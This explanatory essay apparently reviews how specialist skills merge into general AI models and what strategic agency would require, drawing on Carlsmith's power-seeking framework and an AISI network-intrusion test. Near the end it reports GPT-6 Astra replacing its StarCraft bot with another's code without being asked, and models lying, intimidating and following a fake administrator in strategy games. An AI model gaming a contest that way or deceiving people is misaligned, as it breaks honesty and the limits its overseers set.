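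Learning this way, known as on-policy distillation, takes more resources. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) points out that the student has to generate new attempts throughout training, which for agents requires a live environment. The extra resources can be worthwhile even in chess, where recorded positions are plentiful. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) found that training a chess network on a fixed outside set of positions, instead of positions from its own games, improved its tactics on individual moves, but its strength over whole games collapsed.

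### Specialists merged into one language model

Developers of language models now use distillation to combine skills. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek started from one base model and used reinforcement learning to train specialists in six domains, including mathematics, programming and web search. The specialists then generated training examples for the final model. DeepSeek reports that models trained on these examples scored only slightly below the specialists, and that further reinforcement learning closed the gap.

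*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaced DeepSeek's mixed reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers. The student writes an answer and learns mainly from the teacher for that kind of task.

In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of combining skills, all starting from the same 30-billion-parameter model. They trained specialists in mathematics, following instructions and fixing software bugs, then measured how much of each specialist's improvement a combined model kept. On the software test, the starting model solved 35.8% of the problems, the specialist 51.2%, and the on-policy student, one of the combined models, 50.4%. The student therefore kept 95% of the specialist's improvement (14.6 of 15.4 points).

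| Method | Maths | Instructions | Software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning on all three together | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 73% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| Training on the specialists' recorded answers | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
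| Averaging the specialists' weights | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |

Recorded answers were enough for following instructions but much less effective for software tasks. Accumulating mistakes could explain this gap, because a software task can take dozens of steps, each depending on the last. Small differences between the other methods are less reliable because the team tested each software problem only once.

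The method also worked on MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. The student scored slightly higher than the teachers on five of seven tests and at most 2.2 points lower on the other two. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5, adds a reward for the final result so that no single teacher limits the student, according to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026).

However, the teachers in these experiments were closely related to the student. When Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with a much larger and stronger model, the student's score on one mathematics competition fell from 65.3% to 51.6%, below its starting score of 54.5%. With another version of the loss, it fell to 0.4%. Before training, the stronger model's token probabilities differed from the student's almost five times as much as the specialist's did. An expert can therefore be a poor teacher, at least with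 this method, if it reaches good answers in a way that the student rarely does.

The student also needs to learn from the right specialist teacher at each point in a task. Most of these systems choose the teacher by a task label, but a real task may switch from mathematics to programming halfway through. *Distill What You Trust* (2026) estimates how reliable each teacher is at every token by measuring how far its preferences differ from those of a shared reference model. Without any labels, this closed 91.5% of the gap between the student and its teachers in one setting and 98.0% in another. The best earlier method without labels closed about 54% in both.

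### Two unseen browser games

These results concern skills that the teachers already had. *Conflict-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation in Aligned Action Spaces for Cross-Game Generalization* (Yi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a student could also play games that none of its teachers knew. Here the teachers were hand-written rules that read a game's internal data, such as the coordinates of a ball. The student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, received only screenshots and written instructions.

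One student learned from teachers for Boxel Rebound and Stack, then played GeoDash, where the player jumps over spikes. The other learned from teachers for Breakout, NS-Shaft and Cubefield, then played Doodle Jump, where the character bounces up from platform to platform.

The teachers sometimes chose opposite actions in situations that looked alike. In NS-Shaft the player steers towards platforms to land on them, while in Cubefield the player steers away from blocks. The team couldn't measure this conflict by running each teacher in the other games, because each teacher needed its own game's internal data. Instead, they trained a network to copy each teacher from screenshots and tested each copy on all the source games in its group. The better a copy predicted the correct actions, the more weight its teacher's corrections received. The weights, calculated without data from Doodle Jump, were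 2.00 for NS-Shaft's teacher, 0.74 for Breakout's and 0.26 for Cubefield's.

| Method | GeoDash, successes in 30 | Doodle Jump, successes in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Student with weighted teachers | 26 | 24 |
| Student with equally weighted teachers | 7 | 8 |
| Best single-game specialist | 14 | 6 |
| Best of all the baselines | 19 | 12 |
| Fixed rhythm of key presses, ignoring the screen | 16 | 0 |

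The weighted students did better than any single specialist, so they benefited from the combination. They also relied on what they saw, since they succeeded only once in GeoDash and never in Doodle Jump when the picture was frozen at the first frame. These results are evidence for the fourth step, competence in a new environment, though the games were short and simple and paused while the student chose its next action.

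The GeoDash result is less impressive than it looks. An untrained copy of the model never reached the target but got 92.0% of the way on average, against 95.5% for the student. Jumping at a fixed rhythm also succeeded in about half the runs. The gain was much clearer in Doodle Jump, where average progress rose from 63.3% to 91.9%. Each game had a second, higher target, which no method reached because 100 moves were too few. In GeoDash, the student got no further toward that target than the best baseline.

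In tests on six unseen games, including these two, the benefit tended to be smaller when the new game's controls and dynamics were less like those of the source games. Edge Surf was an exception, with the largest gain, probably because the player steers around obstacles much as in Cubefield.

### Learning every task at once

Joint reinforcement learning needs no teachers. One network trains in many environments, and each update combines the rewards from several of them. The network's performance is not limited to a specialist's level, and training on one task may help with another. The main difficulty is interference, in which an update for one task undoes an update for another.

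Imagine a network with a single weight *w*, whose output is simply *w*. Task A requires an output of +1 (steer right) and task B requires −1 (steer left), so their losses are

loss A = (w − 1)² and loss B = (w + 1)²

At *w* = 0, an update for A raises the weight and an update for B lowers it by the same amount, so joint training settles at 0. The agent then drives straight ahead, which is wrong in both tasks. If the network receives a signal *t*, which is +1 in task A and −1 in task B, and outputs *w* · *t*, then *w* = 1 solves both. Some interference can therefore be removed by giving the network an input that identifies the task.

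A separate problem is that a network can have too few weights for all its tasks, which may be one reason for Gato's weak Atari scores. A larger network can help with this, but may not help if the network can't tell which task it is doing.

Training on one task after another makes forgetting more likely, because nothing in the later stages rewards the earlier skill. When Ma and colleagues trained a model on instructions, then mathematics, then software, its performance in mathematics declined during the software stage. Mixing all three domains in each batch avoided most of the damage. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3.2 on a mix of tasks in a single stage to avoid the same problem.

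Researchers can also change how strongly each task affects the weights. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) distilled several specialist teachers into one student. Feedback on following instructions varied several times as much as feedback on mathematics and dominated the updates, and the student did no better than one taught by the best single specialist. Rescaling each domain's feedback improved the result, mostly by reducing the influence of the instruction-following teacher. Rewards of very different sizes cause much the same problem in reinforcement learning, which is why DreamerV3 rescales them.

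Another remedy, often called gradient surgery, removes the part of one task's update that directly opposes another's. If update **a** conflicts with update **b**, it becomes

**a′** = **a** − (**a** · **b** / |**b**|²) **b**

For example, if **a** = (2, 1) and **b** = (−1, 1), then **a′** = (1.5, 1.5), which no longer conflicts with **b**. This works only if both tasks should have equal priority. In Yi and colleagues' browser games, a network trained this way succeeded in none of its 30 attempts at either game. For GeoDash, they attribute the failure to giving useless guidance from Stack the same priority as useful guidance from Boxel Rebound.

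Another option is to penalise changes to the network's existing abilities. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA used an earlier copy of the student as an extra teacher in areas that no specialist covered, according to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026).

Joint training doesn't necessarily take more practice than distillation once the specialists' own training is counted. In Ma and colleagues' study, the distilled student reached about the level of its instruction-following teacher after 25,000 practice attempts and its software teacher after 30,000, while joint reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain to come close. But the specialist teachers had already used 150,000 to 175,000 attempts each. The main benefit of distillation is that it makes the work easier to organise, because separate teams can train their specialists in parallel and a failed run in one domain doesn't force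 the others to start again.

### How much of a chess engine survives?

Chess is hard for both kinds of training because an engine's strength comes partly from searching before each move. An engine can search from a position nobody has seen before, and more search time generally makes it stronger.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) gives an idea of how much this matters. One trained network had a rating of 1,658 Elo when it simply played the move it considered best. With 100,000 searches per move, which took under five seconds on one graphics card, it reached 3,251. Elo ratings predict results from the gap between two players:

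weaker player's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A gap of 400 points gives the weaker player about 9% of the points, and the gap here was almost 1,600.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to train a network to reproduce the results of search without searching. They took positions from 10 million human chess games and had the engine Stockfish evaluate each legal move for 0.05 seconds. The resulting 15.3 billion evaluations would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict Stockfish's estimated chance of winning after each move. To play, it evaluates every legal move once and picks the one with the highest predicted chance.

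| Player | Rating in the study's tournament |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | 2,935 |
| Leela Chess Zero, with a short search | 2,858 |
| Stockfish, 0.05 seconds per move (the teacher) | 2,711 |
| AlphaZero, with a short search | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, no search | 2,418 |
| Distilled transformer, no search | 2,299 |
| AlphaZero, no search | 1,992 |

The student reached grandmaster level against people, with a rating of 2,895 in fast games on the website Lichess. It solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, against 99.8% for its teacher. Nearly every new game soon reaches positions that weren't in the training data, so the student can't have played this well by memorising positions. But it lost much of the engine's superhuman strength. It was 412 points below its teacher, which means an expected score of only about 9% against it.

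Stockfish scored every forced win as a 100% chance of winning, so the student couldn't distinguish a win in three moves from a win in five and sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing any. When its top five moves all looked almost certain to win, the team had Stockfish choose among them, so the student didn't choose every move itself.

Better designs narrow the gap with engines that search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) trained a smaller transformer on games that Leela Chess Zero had played against itself with search. The transformer's layout follows the chessboard more closely, with one token for each square. Without a deep search, it reached a rating of 2,466, against 2,299 for Ruoss and colleagues' network on the same scale, and used about a third of the computation. It still remained well below those engines.

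The network also doesn't have to be designed for chess. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) estimates a rating of 2,630 for a Llama language model trained on chess, compared with 2,682 for Ruoss and colleagues' network in the same test. These ratings come from games against versions of Stockfish and aren't comparable with the tournament ratings. They suggest that a language model can learn a great deal of chess skill, but they don't show whether it can keep all its other abilities as well.

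A distilled network can keep much more of the original network's skill if it also uses search. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, a much smaller distilled network reached a rating of 2,873 with 100,000 searches per move. This was 378 points below the original with the same search, but over 1,200 above the original without search. Engineers who want to preserve a superhuman skill may therefore need to keep the search as well as the network.

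### Calling a specialist

A general model can use a specialist as a tool, which preserves the specialist's search. To play chess, the model can write the position in standard notation, send it to Stockfish with a time limit, and play the move that comes back. If it copies the position and the move correctly, it plays at Stockfish's full strength, so its own chess ability hardly matters. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported in April 2026 that no language model was known to have reached competition level in chess by reasoning in words.

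A middle course is to use the general model for judgement and a separate program to organise the search. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes work in which this combination reached grandmaster level while examining far fewer positions than an engine normally does. The model also played better when it wrote out the search in its own text.

Many skills have no existing specialist, but a model that can program may be able to write one, as the Gemini agents did thousands of times in Minecraft. Luo and colleagues describe Twin, a system that experiments in an unfamiliar game, writes a program to simulate its rules, and checks the program against what happened in the game. It then searches for good moves inside the simulation. Togelius and colleagues' main objection to planning programs no longer applies when a model can write its own simulator, at least where the rules are simple enough to infer.

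Stored programs can also make an agent cheaper to run. In a study of the dungeon game NetHack that Luo and colleagues summarise, giving a model a ready-made library of code skills nearly tripled its progress and cut the cost of each episode by 86%. The model ran each skill with one decision instead of choosing every step. Most of the benefit remained when the model could also choose individual steps, which let it act when no stored skill fitted.

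The main weakness of having a general model call expert tools is speed. A chess engine can answer in a fraction of a second, but the general model still has to detect that the engine is needed, call it and process the reply. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per response in a set of games described in text. It beat a faster model in five of six types of game when the games paused for its responses. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.5 points out of 100, compared with 13.5 for the faster model.

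Developers can have a fast specialist model operate the controls and use a general model only for occasional instructions, as DeepMind did when Gemini Pro instructed SIMA 2. Similarly, in PUBG Ally, an AI teammate in a commercial shooting game, a language model makes the high-level choices and a faster layer handles movement and combat.

### Comparing the routes

| | Distillation | Joint reinforcement learning | Tool use |
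|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Training every specialist, then the student | A long run with access to every environment | Little or no training, but a cost for every call |
| Speed in use | That of one network | That of one network | That of the general model plus the tool |
| Skill kept | 91% to 95% of specialists' gains in language models; much less when the skill depends on search | 84% to 91% of specialists' gains in the same language-model study | All of it, if the model uses the tool correctly |
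| Help with new tasks | Some in similar browser games | Possible, if the tasks have enough in common | None from a fixed tool; more if the model can write new ones |

The percentages come from skills that language models already partly had, so they may not apply to a skill the student lacks entirely, or to a teacher as different from a language model as a chess engine is.

Tool use is the easiest way to add a superhuman skill that already exists as a program, and the agent keeps all its existing skills. But calling Stockfish doesn't make the agent better at shogi. Methods that change the network's weights at least make such transfer possible. Luo and colleagues describe a study of 120 training runs in which more varied game worlds improved performance in related worlds but gave limited gains in distant ones. Skill with the controls transferred more widely than knowledge of any particular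 world.

An agent can call a slow but powerful program when it has time to decide and use a distilled network when it must act quickly. A skill can also move from a program to a network. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, a language model first writes a game-playing skill as code, and a small network then learns to reproduce it.

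## What does an agent with many skills need to act strategically?

An agent that can call a chess engine, write its own tools and play hundreds of games may still be unable to run a company or win an election. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* names advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness as three properties that would make an AI system's pursuit of power worth taking seriously.

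### Carlsmith's three properties

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples include hacking, persuasion and political strategy. A program that could break into well-defended networks better than any human expert would qualify even if it couldn't drive a car. A system could also consist of many smaller systems working together. Carlsmith admits that the standard is imprecise, partly because the skills that confer power change with society and technology.

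Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. An example is planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. A program that writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify, because it doesn't use the plan to choose its own actions. The objective can come from someone else, so a system that plans only after a person gives it a task still counts.

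Strategic awareness requires a model of the world that represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. As a rough test, Carlsmith asks whether the system could answer certain questions about as well as a person could, such as what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. The system must also use this knowledge when it plans. A language model might write a good essay about corporate takeovers and still lack strategic awareness if none of that knowledge affects what it does.

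AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program, has only one of the three properties. Carlsmith counts it as an agentic planner because it looks ahead with a model of the game in order to win. But skill at chess confers very little power, and AlphaZero's model covers only the board, so it can't represent the computer it runs on or the people who could switch that computer off.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* links strategic awareness to a narrower idea, situational awareness, which is a system's awareness that it is an AI and of whether it is in training or in use. A system could have strategic awareness without situational awareness if, for example, it had a good model of governments and markets but could not tell whether its current task was a test.

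### How the game agents compare

| Agent | Advanced capability | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | No | Yes | No |
| Gato | No | Doubtful: it learned to predict the next recorded action | No |
| XLand agents | No | Unclear | No |
| DreamerV3 | No | Unclear: it practises in a world model but doesn't look ahead during play | No |
| SIMA 2 | No | Yes, over short periods | Gemini supplies some of the knowledge, but the tests didn't need it |
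| Gemini 4 agents in Minecraft | Not tested | Yes | As for SIMA 2 |

The entries for planning are the least certain, because behaviour alone often doesn't show whether an agent is planning. Carlsmith leaves open whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, is an agentic planner. The program carries out complex, flexible strategies over long periods, but it may not represent the long-term consequences of its actions. The same doubt applies to an XLand agent that shuffles cubes until they form the right pattern.

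The last column is clearer. Agents that learned only from games have no strategic awareness, and their training couldn't have given them any. XLand, for example, contains cubes, ramps and opponents, but no computers, companies or electricity supply.

### From ten seconds to a day

The agents also worked over very different periods:

| Agent and task | Time span | Source of the goal |
|---|---|---|
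| SIMA, one instruction | About 10 seconds | A command that a user typed |
| XLand agent, one episode | 2 minutes | A goal generator that DeepMind wrote |
| DreamerV3, one Minecraft episode | Up to 30 minutes | Rewards that the researchers set for 12 milestones |
| Dreamer 4, one Minecraft episode | 1 hour | A fixed sequence of task prompts from the researchers |
| Gemini 4 agents, one Minecraft run | 27 hours 14 minutes | One objective from the researchers: defeat the Ender Dragon |

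The Minecraft run lasted almost 10,000 times as long as a typical SIMA instruction, but a long run doesn't require equally long plans. An agent can keep going for a day by solving one small problem after another, and the Gemini agents acted through short programs that typically lasted about half a minute. An early step that is useful only much later is better evidence of long-range planning. For example, the agents lit the portal to the Nether to prepare for a fight many hours away. However, they were slow to deal with the dragon's healing crystals, which is evidence against long-range planning.

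People supplied the goal in every case, directly or through a program they had written. The agents can still count as planners under Carlsmith's definition, but they didn't have to decide what was worth pursuing or how to recognise success, which is a hard part of strategy. The Gemini agents chose all their intermediate goals themselves. Those goals matter most to Carlsmith's argument, because power is useful for reaching many final goals, including ones that people assign.

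### Will breadth bring strategy?

On one view, strategy is another skill that models will gain from broader training. A strategist has to predict what others will do, remember what they did, persuade them and plan ahead, and general-purpose models already do each of these to some degree. Carlsmith gives two reasons to expect planning and strategic awareness to come from broad training. First, it seems hard to keep a system ignorant of its strategic situation when it is trained on large amounts of internet text. Second, many useful jobs have little training data, so the most efficient way to automate them may be to train one planner with a broad picture of the world, perhaps in environments with many competing agents, and then fine-tune it for each job.

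The opposing view is that strategy needs things that games don't supply, above all an accurate picture of one's real situation. Reinforcement learning improves the abilities that the reward depends on, and no reward in Breakout or XLand depends on an agent knowing who owns the servers it runs on. Games can also be restarted, so an XLand agent could fail at millions of tasks without lasting harm, but a government can't replay a war to find out which opening works best. The XLand agents also struggled when regularities broke, and rivals in business or war have good reason to break them.

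Carlsmith warns against being too sure what strategy requires. People have often argued that an AI will need some ability for a task because humans use it, and such arguments have often been wrong. For example, the self-driving cars of the early 2020s had little broad understanding of what was going on, though driving might seem to require it.

The two views are partly about different kinds of breadth. Training on a greater variety of games seems to improve skills that games share, such as moving around and handling objects, while knowledge of companies, laws and data centres comes from text. An agent like SIMA 2 therefore gets the background knowledge for strategic awareness from Gemini, however few games it has played. This makes the objection about games much weaker for such agents, but we still don't know how well they can use what they have learned to follow a coherent plan over a long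 time.

### Cicero, and Diplomacy without a planner

The board game Diplomacy tests planning and persuasion together. Seven players each control a European power around 1901. They negotiate, often in private, and then submit their orders at the same time, so a player can promise support and attack instead.

Meta's Cicero, presented in 2022, reached human-level play in the game Diplomacy by combining a 2.7-billion-parameter language model with separate planning algorithms (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, *Democratizing Diplomacy*, 2025). Roughly, the planner chose the moves and the language model conducted the negotiations that went with them. Both depended on extensive training on human play.

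A 2024 analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues, cited by Duffy and colleagues, found that Cicero succeeded mainly through superior strategy rather than communication, although its conversation attracted attention. Its planner gave it agentic planning, but only for Diplomacy. Cicero could negotiate over Belgium without representing anything about the real country, so combining a language model with a planner didn't give it strategic awareness.

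By 2025, general-purpose models could play full games of Diplomacy, including the negotiations, without special training. Duffy and colleagues gave each model a written description of the board and a list of legal moves, and had it play France 20 times against six copies of the small model Devstral-Small. Larger models tended to do better, and scores correlated fairly well (0.65) with the models' chatbot ratings, which fits the view that strategic skill improves with general ability.

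The models still played clumsily. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of their orders, and they often ordered their units to hold their positions. When the team rewrote the prompt to demand attacks, the share of hold orders from another small model, Mistral-Small, fell from 58.9% to 24.1%, and Devstral-Small's wins rose from three games in ten to nine in ten. The models' need to be told to attack shows a considerable gap in their planning, but a page of instructions can evidently fill it.

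Good relations could also limit an agent's gains. OpenAI's o3 stayed friendly with other players even while it built a large army. Without negotiation, it beat the model Kimi K2 by 3.1 points on a scale where each supply centre (a territory that supports a unit) held at the end adds one point. The lead shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.65 points when players could negotiate. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies.

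In a separate test, the team had several models play Turkey, which all the other powers regarded as an enemy, and try to win those powers over. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. But Mistral-Small played all the other powers, and a command from a fake administrator shifted its allegiance more than any honest argument did. Success against it is therefore weak evidence that a model or tactic would persuade people.

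The main benchmark had no human opponents, so it doesn't show whether general models have caught up with Cicero. *DipLLM* (2025) compared a language model directly with Cicero, but that model was fine-tuned for the game, and the comparison left out negotiation. The models in both studies are also more than a year old. Diplomacy can still give models a long task. In Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?*, seven general models played one another in games lasting up to 36 hours.

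### Scheming well, planning unevenly

Later tests suggest that general models are better at short-term scheming than at long-term strategy. In *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), models led two fictional nuclear powers through a series of crises. They could announce one intention and act on another, and they remembered earlier shocks. They tried deception and intimidation, and wrote about 760,000 words of reasoning about their rivals and themselves.

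In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had models play many matches of Blood on the Clocktower, in which a secret evil team tries to kill off the good players before they identify and execute its leader. The evil players have to agree on a false story that will hold up as new information comes out. Patel found that models could run such conspiracies as evil players and expose them as good players, but that their long-range strategy and reasoning were still limited.

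*I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026) describes a game of Civilization in which a model's long plan failed. By the middle of the game, the model led in trade, had alliances on every border and was close to a diplomatic victory. Meanwhile, over about a hundred turns, French culture spread into every city on the map. By the time the model responded, it had no peaceful way to stop this. It destroyed Toulouse with two nuclear devices around turn 305, and France won anyway. One game can't establish how often this happens, but the failure resembles the Gemini agents' trouble with the crystals. In both cases, the model pursued its current plan competently, but the most important fact had little effect on what it did.

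There is also some evidence that models look beyond the game for a way to win. In Kai McPheeters's contest StarSkirmish, each language model has an hour to program a bot that plays StarCraft. Clubic's *GPT-6 Astra a tenté de tricher à StarCraft* reports that, after repeated losses to strong opponents, GPT-6 Astra replaced its own bot, without being asked, with a copy of Stardust, the top-ranked human-written bot. McPheeters undid the swap and let the model continue with its earlier code.

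This falls well short of strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense, since programmers often reuse existing code without any thought of power. But an agent trained only to play StarCraft couldn't have done it, because it can't observe or act on other people's code, while a general model's options include whatever its computer can access.

### Could the skills stay in separate services?

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about future technologies, argued in 2019 that very capable AI could consist of many separate services, such as translation, design and forecasting, that need not merge into one agent. If so, society could have superhuman ability in every domain that confers power without any single system planning across those domains.

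Carlsmith partly agrees, granting that translating a text or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require planning or awareness, that specialisation has real advantages, and that the danger of strategic agents is a reason to build something else. He expects any strategic agents to exist alongside many other kinds of systems, some of which may help to keep them in check.

But separate services can together form a strategic agent. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's long-term planning with several systems. One proposes plans, a second predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of people would judge them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks for further systems. Together they plan how to raise the company's earnings, though no single component has that aim. People could take over some steps, such as the legal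 check, but Carlsmith thinks competition may push them out again as the machines get faster. Drexler disputes this.

A more practical reply is that companies already build and sell general models as single agents. In its launch announcement, OpenAI presents GPT-6 Astra as the state of the art in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. Customers evidently want one system that can move between these without someone connecting a specialist model for each.

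This is strong evidence against the prediction that separate networks would provide different services, but weaker evidence against the prediction that their work would be bounded. Most customers give such a model a task, and it stops working when the task is finished. One network can therefore provide many services without pursuing a continuing aim of its own. How safe this is depends on how long and open-ended the tasks become.

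### A test on a simulated company network

Hacking is on Carlsmith's list of skills that confer power. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulation of a fictional research company's computer network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zero Energy had stronger security controls than the small, weakly defended network that a model first beat in April and, unlike that network, had no deliberately planted way in.

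Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. Twelve successes in a row rule out luck as the main explanation, but the model could still fail sometimes, since one with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* gives a median of about 15 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and says that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

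Several conditions favoured the models. A setup error initially gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it gave them no login details. Their safeguards against misuse were off, the internet was off, and no human team was defending the network. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. It adds that many real companies may be less secure than the simulation. AISI regards the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

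The test is good evidence of agentic planning. The models worked for hours towards a distant goal with no known route to it and no guide to the network, whereas Minecraft has thousands of guides. Mathur reports that AISI saw them form and test hypotheses and adapt to unfamiliar problems. Similarly, OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cyber capability includes devising and carrying out new attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

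The result comes close to Carlsmith's standard for advanced capability, but doesn't show whether the models meet that standard, because it requires a comparison with the best humans and a success rate alone doesn't provide that comparison. The result provides almost no evidence either way about strategic awareness. AISI supplied the goal, which lay inside the simulated network, so the models didn't need to understand their own position in the world to succeed.

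### EVE Online

DeepMind's work with EVE Online is aimed at the weakness in long-range strategy. Thousands of players share the game's universe, and its trade networks, alliances and wars come from what they do. Moufarek and Bolton (2026), in *From Atari to EVE Online*, list four abilities that DeepMind wants to study there:

- learning new skills without losing old ones;
- remembering for far longer than a model's context allows;
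- planning over weeks, months or even years;
- dealing with many others through cooperation, competition, negotiation and trade.

Even the shortest of these planning periods, a week, is about six times as long as the Minecraft run. DeepMind also plans to use EVE Frontier, a related game whose rules players can change, so an agent there would have to adapt to mechanics that didn't exist during its training.

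As of early December 2026, DeepMind doesn't appear to have published results from the project. Starting on an offline copy of the game protects live players, but it also removes the people whose alliances and betrayals make the game a test of strategy. The copy can test memory and patience, but testing the fourth ability will depend on how well other AI agents can stand in for thousands of human rivals.

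## How quickly could narrow superhuman skills come together?

Specialised programs reached the medal standard in olympiad mathematics in 2024, and general-purpose models did so a year later. In chess, a specialised computer beat the world champion in 1997, and general-purpose models still play like casual club players. So there is no single speed at which skills come together, and even a fast merger of skills would leave other things to wait for. At least three delays separate today's specialists from a strategically capable agent:

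- the merging delay, from a specialist's skill to the same skill in a general agent;
- the generalising delay, from many trained skills to competence at new tasks;
- the strategy delay, from competence to using it for aims that take months or years.

Developing a skill and merging it into a general model can happen at the same time. The first models known to break into AISI's Zero Energy network were general-purpose, so there was apparently no merging delay for that skill.

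### How long merging has taken

| Skill and standard | First specialist | First general model at a comparable level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics, medal standard | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 (silver) | Reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2025 (gold) | 1 year |
| Minecraft, finding a diamond | VPT, 2022 | By September 2026 at the latest, when Claude Opus 5 finished the whole game | At most 4 years |
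| Atari, human level in many games | DeepMind's DQN, 2015 | Gato, 2022 (23 games) | 7 years |
| Diplomacy, human level with negotiation | Cicero, 2022 | None shown | 4 years so far |
| Chess, world-champion level | Deep Blue, 1997 | None | 29 years so far |

The specialist and the general model in each row seldom did exactly the same task. AlphaProof worked in a formal language whose proofs a computer can check. It started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more through practice, according to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). People translated the olympiad problems into that language, and some solutions took days. The general models of 2025 passed a stricter test, because they read the problems in ordinary English and finished within the contest's time limit.

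In Minecraft, by contrast, Claude had the advantage, because it used 37 high-level tools that people had written for the game, while VPT played with a mouse and keyboard. In Atari, DQN trained a new network for every game, whereas Gato used one network but learned by imitating specialist agents. Gato is also not a general-purpose language model. The language models that tried the Atari game Phoenix in 2024 did no better than random play, so general-purpose language models may not have closed the Atari gap yet.

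Five cases are too few for a reliable average, and they are biased toward quick merging. People remember specialists that succeeded, usually at tasks with clear rules and a score, and those tasks are also the easiest to pass on to a general model. Leaving out the gaps that haven't closed makes merging look even quicker. The three closed cases average four years, if Minecraft took the full four. Including Diplomacy and chess at their current lengths raises the average to nine years, and it will keep rising while either gap stays open.

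### Where general models stand in chess

In August 2025, Google's data-science platform Kaggle held a chess tournament for general-purpose models. The Independent's *Elon Musk’s Grok loses to Sam Altman’s OpenAI in AI chess tournament* reports that OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by four games to nil in the final. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, whose rating peaked at 2,882, commentated and estimated o3's rating at around 1,200 and Grok 4's at around 800.

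In the games that Kaggle used for its ranking, the models received only text and had no tools and no check on whether their moves were legal, according to Chessdom. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led that ranking, and Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes a significant improvement over the Gemini 2.5 models. Even so, the strongest model on a later benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was rated only 1,149, just ahead of GPT-5.5. The models sometimes tried illegal moves, which suggests they had lost track of the board.

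The difference between 1,200 and 1,149 doesn't show a decline, because Carlsen was estimating and ratings from different pools of players aren't comparable, according to the notes to *LLM Chess*, another leaderboard. The benchmark also predates GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may play better. But both ratings are far below a grandmaster's, which is usually 2,500 or more.

This lag probably reflects low demand more than difficulty. After Grok 4's performance in the tournament, Elon Musk wrote that xAI had "spent almost no effort on chess". A Llama language model trained on chess reached an estimated rating of 2,630, so transformers can learn the game. But few customers need a chatbot that plays chess at Carlsen's level, and those who do can connect one to Stockfish. Developers put far more effort into mathematics, partly because they hoped that better mathematical reasoning would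 help elsewhere. A long delay in merging a skill may therefore only mean that developers had little reason to hurry, and they are unlikely to neglect a skill that confers power in the same way.

### Why the other delays could be longer

Once a specialist model exists, most of the hard work of teaching its skill to another network is done. Its developers have already found a way to score attempts, built a training environment, and collected or generated successful examples. They can then train a general model on the specialist's outputs, or let the general model call the specialist as a tool.

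None of this help is available for a task that nobody has trained on. Merging a thousand specialists would not shorten the work on a new task unless their skills transfer to it. Training on a thousand games helped NitroGen a good deal with combat in a new action game, but hardly at all with the tasks specific to that game.

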